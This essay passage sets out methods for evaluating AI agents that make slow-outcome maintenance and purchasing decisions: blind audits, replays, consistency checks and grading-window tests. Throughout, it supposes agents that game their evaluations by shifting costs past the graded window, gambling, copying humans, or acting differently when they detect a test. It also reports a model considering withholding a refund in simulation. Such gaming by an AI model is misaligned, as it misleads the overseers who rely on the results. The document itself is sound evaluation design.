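The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). A company that overhauls eight compressors a year would need about 140 years to make that many decisions. An agent that places 2,400 orders a year would need only six months, but the company would still have to wait five years for the last results, and it would probably have replaced the agent twice by then.

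Knowing how a decision turned out also distorts people's judgment of it, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed, although the physician had known the same facts both times. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result, and found a larger effect. Even people who said that results should not count showed the bias.

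Experts also judge decisions by their outcomes. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors of trainee doctors gave the trainee's work in each of six cases a mark out of 10, where 6 is a pass. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lung. Across the six cases, the same work averaged 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, so the supervisors may not have noticed that the outcome had influenced them.

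The trainee had overlooked the other diagnosis in both versions, so the passing mark was arguably the wrong one. Passing a bad decision is also the greater danger with deferred maintenance, because a bad deferral usually ends well, and a reviewer who knows it ended well will tend to approve it.

Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result may be a sign that the decision maker ignored a warning. A full record of the decision removes most of this reason for considering the result.

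### Blind audits

In a blind audit, experts judge a decision from its record without knowing how it turned out. Nobody knows the outcome of a recent decision yet, but someone has to hide the outcome of an older one. In the Norwegian study *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, two obstetricians from other hospitals read summaries of breech deliveries that had ended in a death, mixed with others for comparison. The summaries left out the baby's condition, and each obstetrician separately noted any departure from the guidelines.

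A summary can bias auditors who don't know the result if the person who wrote it did. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a researcher who unconsciously overstates or understates details for a review committee. A record written on the day of the decision avoids this because its writer can't yet know the result.

A single auditor is unreliable. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012), Forster, Taljaard and colleagues gave 30 physicians the same 319 reports on patients who had developed problems after leaving hospital. One physician blamed the medical care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. Forster and colleagues calculated that three reviewers would all have to blame the care for anyone to be 95% sure it was at fault. This assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently,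 so three copies of the same language model would not be enough.

AI auditors can also be swayed by other assessments they are shown. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked a database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also seen a false warning from a supposed expert scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores also influence AI judges, and that giving the judges an explicit warning did not reduce the effect where the researchers tried it. Removing earlier scores from the file is therefore safer than telling an AI auditor to ignore them.

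A blind audit can catch a missing option, a calculation error or a reading that the agent ignored. It will miss a mistake that the experts share, such as the belief at Torrance that a failure would cost only money. An agent could pass by leaving an unfavorable reading out of a well-argued record, so the auditors should take some readings directly from the plant's systems.

### Replaying old decisions

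An agent can also redo past decisions using only the information available at the time. Researchers call this backtesting. For example, a company could give the agent its 2019 files on a compressor, ask whether to defer the overhaul, and compare the answer with what happened.

The training data of a model trained in 2026 contains a lot of information about the years after 2019. It probably includes nothing about this compressor, but it does include the steep rise in transformer prices and lead times. If asked to replay a transformer purchase from 2019, the model would order early and look far-sighted because of that information.

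Even a vague memory of an outcome greatly improves a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models such a memory as pulling the forecast part of the way towards the truth. Suppose a compressor failed, and without any memory of the failure the agent would have put the chance at 10%. Its Brier penalty would have been 0.81. If a memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 55%, the penalty falls to 0.20. That drop is three-quarters of the improvement the agent would get from knowing the outcome for certain.

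Answers can also leak through search rankings and later edits. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" with results limited to the years before 2020. The results still leaned towards American politics, although the date became linked with politics only after the events of January 2021. Web pages can also change while keeping their original date. A plant's database has the same problem if technicians edit old work orders, so a replay should use archived copies.

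The choice of cases can also give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller could not confirm a "no" until 2040. In one published set of forecasting questions, at least 10% were trivial for this kind of reason. If a company replays only the decisions people remember, it will mostly replay disasters, and an agent that overhauls everything will score very well. The company should instead replay every decision from a chosen period.

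The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. Four of five leading models seemed to have leaked answers even when every event came after their cutoffs. A model legitimately knows more about the months near its cutoff, so it does better on the earlier events whether or not it has memorized anything. Three other checks are more useful:

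- Look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff itself. Honest knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized answers stop abruptly.
- Compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. The two must be about equally good with recent information. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, leakage seemed to appear where a better match had shown none.
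- Ask the same question in many wordings. This can reveal partial memories but cannot measure their effect, and it misses answers that the model has memorized completely.

A clean result from these checks is not proof, since most of Zhang and Stadie's tests could detect only fairly large leaks.

An auditor can also examine the agent's stated reasons. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a model's explanation into separate claims, find out when each claim became public, and weight each by how much it moved the forecast. They tested this on events that three models could not have memorized. When the models used a search tool with a date limit, 17% to 19% of the weight still came from information that became public after the limit. Checking each claim and replacing the late ones cut that to 3% to 4%. However, the method cannot catch a memory that influences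 the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

The best cases for evaluating decisions with slow outcomes are old ones whose results came after the model's release, such as a deferral from 2021 that ended in a failure last month. The model cannot have read about the failure, though it may know what happened to prices and suppliers in between.

A replay tests judgment against real events, which an audit cannot do, but the records show only the results of what the company actually did. An agent can also pass a replay by gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that picks the winner of an evenly balanced election and bases every other forecast on that guess. It will beat a more careful rival half the time. An agent that always bets on rising lead times would do very well in a replay of 2019 to 2025, so a company should replay at least two periods that went differently.

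### Starting from a real history

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes a mixture of replay and simulation. Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, whose agents run a café in Stockholm, a shop in San Francisco and several radio stations. These businesses produce mistakes that nobody would have thought to test for, but each happens only once, which shows that the mistake is possible but not how likely it is. For example, when a listener asked for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, one station's agent, a Gemini model, played it.

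Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and simulates what follows. It replayed a song request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. In some trials, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care, then played it anyway.

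Using a real business's history also makes the test harder for an agent to recognize. In a fully simulated business, a Claude model considered withholding a refund because the customer was not real. Petersson reports that agents in copied businesses seem much less aware of the simulation, especially in the first few turns, but that finding is based partly on asking the agents, which is weak evidence.

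A company could copy its maintenance system on the morning of a difficult decision about deferring work on a compressor, and have the agent make that decision 25 times. This would show how consistent the agent is and whether it uses the evidence in the file, but not whether the compressor survives, because everything after the copy is simulated. The agent could also behave better than usual if it realizes it is in a copy.

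Real histories are especially useful for testing how agents handle censored evidence. When Andon Labs asked its café agent to justify the opening hours, the agent replied that the hours were the best ones because it had no sales at other times, but the café had never been open at other times. A parts buyer makes the same mistake if it sees no sales of an out-of-stock part and concludes that there is no demand for it.

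### Consistency and interim forecasts

Some forecasts must be wrong whatever happens, because they contradict each other. Suppose an agent puts the compressor's chance of failure at 9% in the first year of a deferral, 12% in the second if it survives the first, and 16% in the third if it survives the second. Its chance of failure over all three years must then be

1 − 0.91 × 0.88 × 0.84 ≈ 33%.

If the agent, asked separately, says 20%, the company knows at once that at least one of the four figures is wrong.

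In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested ten such rules on a range of models and compared the violations with the models' later accuracy. The most useful rule, which resembles the compressor example, was that the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. Violations of another rule, that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, correlated with error at 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. A company should therefore use several rules and give most weight to the conditional one.

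Checking that forecasts are consistent is even more important for agents built from several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) asked different models about different outcomes of the same event. The three probabilities for the party of New York's next governor were 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%. A purchasing system that uses one model to forecast demand and another to forecast delays could contradict itself in the same way.

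Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. An agent that answers 50% to everything will pass several of the rules, and one that puts the compressor's risk at 2% a year and 6% over three years is consistent and badly wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had an untrained language model reconcile contradictory forecasts. The model removed every contradiction they measured, but the average Brier penalty rose by 4%. They then trained a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasons behind them, which removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and cut the penalty by 9%. Without the reasons, the penalty fell by less than 3%. An agent that contradicts itself should therefore re-examine its evidence, because adjusting the numbers until they add up may only hide the error.

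A company can also check whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other, even before their outcomes are known. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely choices follow expected utility, the rule of weighing each result by its probability and its value. But in simulations, a realistic number of choices revealed little about the beliefs and values behind them. If a scheduler defers too often, its choices alone won't show whether it underestimates the risk or cares too little about failures, which is another reason to have it write down its forecasts.

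Scoring an agent's forecasts of interim events can catch an agent that is consistently wrong. If it forecasts a 10% chance that each inspection will find a fault, and the true chance is 20%, about 85 inspections would give an 80% chance of exposing the error. That is far fewer than the 1,140 decisions needed to compare failure rates. A good score won't show that the agent understands what happens in year four. An agent could also get a good score by forecasting only near-certain events, so someone else should choose which events it forecasts.

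### Changing the graded window

An agent may make decisions that turn out well only for as long as it expects someone to check them. A company can test for this by giving the agent the same cases twice and changing only the stated grading date.

The compressor in the maintenance example has a best overhaul interval of five years. The company prepares 200 files, 40 each for machines that have run four, five, six, seven and eight years since their last overhaul. No inspection is available that would make deferral safer. The instructions come in two versions, one stating that the agent will be graded on costs over one year and the other over ten. Only the machines at four years should wait, but an agent that minimizes one year's costs will also defer those at five, six and seven years, as the earlier calculation showed.

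| What the agent does | Deferral rate, told one year | Deferral rate, told ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizes the company's long-run costs | 20% | 20% |
| Minimizes costs within the graded window | 80% | 20% |
| Defers out of habit, whatever it is told | 80% | 80% |
| Overhauls everything | 0% | 0% |

These rates are calculated, and a real agent's would be less tidy. A large gap between the two columns would show that the agent moves costs past the end of the window. A company that looked only at the gap would miss an agent that defers out of habit, so it should also compare both rates with the correct one. The four-year-old machines are included to catch an agent that tries to look careful by never deferring.

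Both versions should state the real aim, such as the lowest cost over the life of the plant, and mention the grading separately. An agent told only that it will be graded over one year might reasonably conclude that the company wants low costs this year, and deferring would then be obedient.

A variation keeps the window at one year but moves its last day from December to June. If postponed work piles up just after whichever date the agent was given, the agent is probably planning around that date. Researchers could run the same test in SMB Bench, where Bansal and colleagues grade the agent once, after day 89. They could announce a different last day and check whether the agent runs down its stock before then.

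An agent that recognizes the test can still pass it by behaving as if someone will check its decisions in year ten. The company should mix the test files with ordinary work and compare the results with the agent's real deferrals near the end of each budget year.

### Deciding in parallel

In the next test, the agent decides live cases alongside the people who now handle them, but only the people's decisions take effect. This soon reveals practical faults, such as a stock count that is a week old or a supplier the agent cannot contact. For the comparison to be fair, the agent and the people need the same information.

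The most useful decisions to evaluate are those on which the agent and a human disagree. If the parts-buying agent agrees with the human buyer on 90% of 200 orders a month, they will disagree on 60 orders in three months. Experts can judge these without knowing which order came from the agent. If they preferred the agent's order in 39 of the 60, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

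The main weakness of testing an agent while a human makes the actual decisions is that the effects of the agent's errors never build up. If the agent would order slightly too little every month, the human buyer's orders still refill the shelf, so the agent starts each month with healthy stock. The company can keep a separate record of what the stock would have been under the agent's orders. This method doesn't work for machines, because when a human shuts down a compressor that the agent would have left running, nobody can observe the wear that would have followed.

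An agent could pass this test by copying the human buyer. If it sees the buyer's order first, or has learned the buyer's habits from old records, it will agree nearly every time and add nothing. The company should log the agent's decision before the buyer makes one, and treat agreement as weak evidence of skill.

### When many agents decide alike

A parallel run at one company also can't show what happens when every company uses the same kind of agent. *AGI-Complete Evaluation* (Leibo, 2024) gives the example of AI assistants that book tables at many restaurants and later cancel all but one. Restaurants can tolerate one customer who does this, but if everyone does it, they will charge for cancellations or stop taking bookings by phone. Leibo compares this to a fishery that survives fishing with nets but not with dynamite.

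Cancellable factory slots can have the same problem. Reserving one was by far the best choice in the transformer example, but if fifty agents each reserve slots they may not need, manufacturers will raise the $0.2m fee or stop offering cancellable slots. Each decision would pass a blind audit, even though together they would remove the option that made each one good.

Leibo proposes studying such delayed social effects with agent-based modelling, which simulates many agents responding to one another. A company or regulator could have fifty purchasing agents trade with several simulated manufacturers for ten years, then see what happens to fees and queues. Leibo expects such simulations to improve as the agents in them do. The proposal has no results yet, and its usefulness depends on how realistically the simulated manufacturers react. It would be more useful for finding problems to watch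 for than for predicting next year's fee.

### A register to score years later

The last test is to score the agent's decisions and forecasts when the results arrive. A company can prepare for this by keeping a dated register of them, including the ones that people overruled. It should fix the scoring rule in advance, since otherwise outcome bias will return when the decisions are scored in five years' time.

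A register of decisions and forecasts can eventually expose a mistake that the agent and all the auditors shared. The results will come too late to decide whether that agent deserved its authority, and one company will rarely have enough results. An industry body or insurer would be better placed to run the register, since about 140 companies with eight overhauls each would make about 1,100 decisions a year. An agent could still do well by luck, by registering only its safest decisions, or by making forecasts too vague to score. Registering every decision automatically would prevent the agent from choosing only the safest ones.

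Old registers also help to test new models, because forecasts saved before an event cannot contain leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers about past events with forecasts that related models had made in real time, and found a sign of leakage at GPT-5.5's training cutoff.

The company can also use the register to check whether the faster tests work. If, after five years, agents that did well in blind audits have caused no fewer failures than the others, the company should stop relying on those audits. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues have prepared a similar test for consistency, with 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

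### How much evidence to require

No study has established how much evidence is enough. The following seems a reasonable minimum before an agent may make decisions that will be expensive to reverse by the time an error shows:

- Three experts have audited 60 randomly chosen decisions without knowing the results, and found no serious error.
- In replays of two different periods, the agent has done at least as well as the company's present method.
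- At least 85 interim forecasts have come due, and the events happened about as often as the agent said they would.
- The agent's deferral rate is close to the correct one and hardly changes with the graded window.
- In three months of parallel decisions, experts preferred the agent's choices at least as often as the manager's.
- Every decision goes into a register, and a named person has the time and money to score it later.

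Even if the agent makes no serious mistakes in 60 decisions, the company can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 5%. At 5%, the parts buyer would place 360 bad orders before the first part arrived. The company should widen the agent's authority in stages, starting with decisions it can still reverse cheaply when the evidence comes in, and limit the total value of orders whose results are still unknown. It should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

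One objection to this standard is that many human managers would fail it. Few have ever had a blind audit or kept a record of their forecasts. If the company rejects an agent for failing and leaves the decisions to someone worse, it makes itself less safe.

The objection is right about the managers, but we have good reasons to ask more of the agent. A manager's bad habit affects one plant, while a model's can affect every company that uses it. An agent is also much easier to test. It can work through 200 overhaul files in an afternoon and then repeat them without remembering the first attempt, which no manager could do.

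But the objection does show that the company should compare the agent with whoever makes the decisions now. The parallel run already collects the manager's choices, and the same experts can audit them. If the agent misses one of the thresholds but clearly does better than the manager, the company could let it make the easily reversible decisions and draft the others for approval. The company should also ask the manager to start writing down forecasts.
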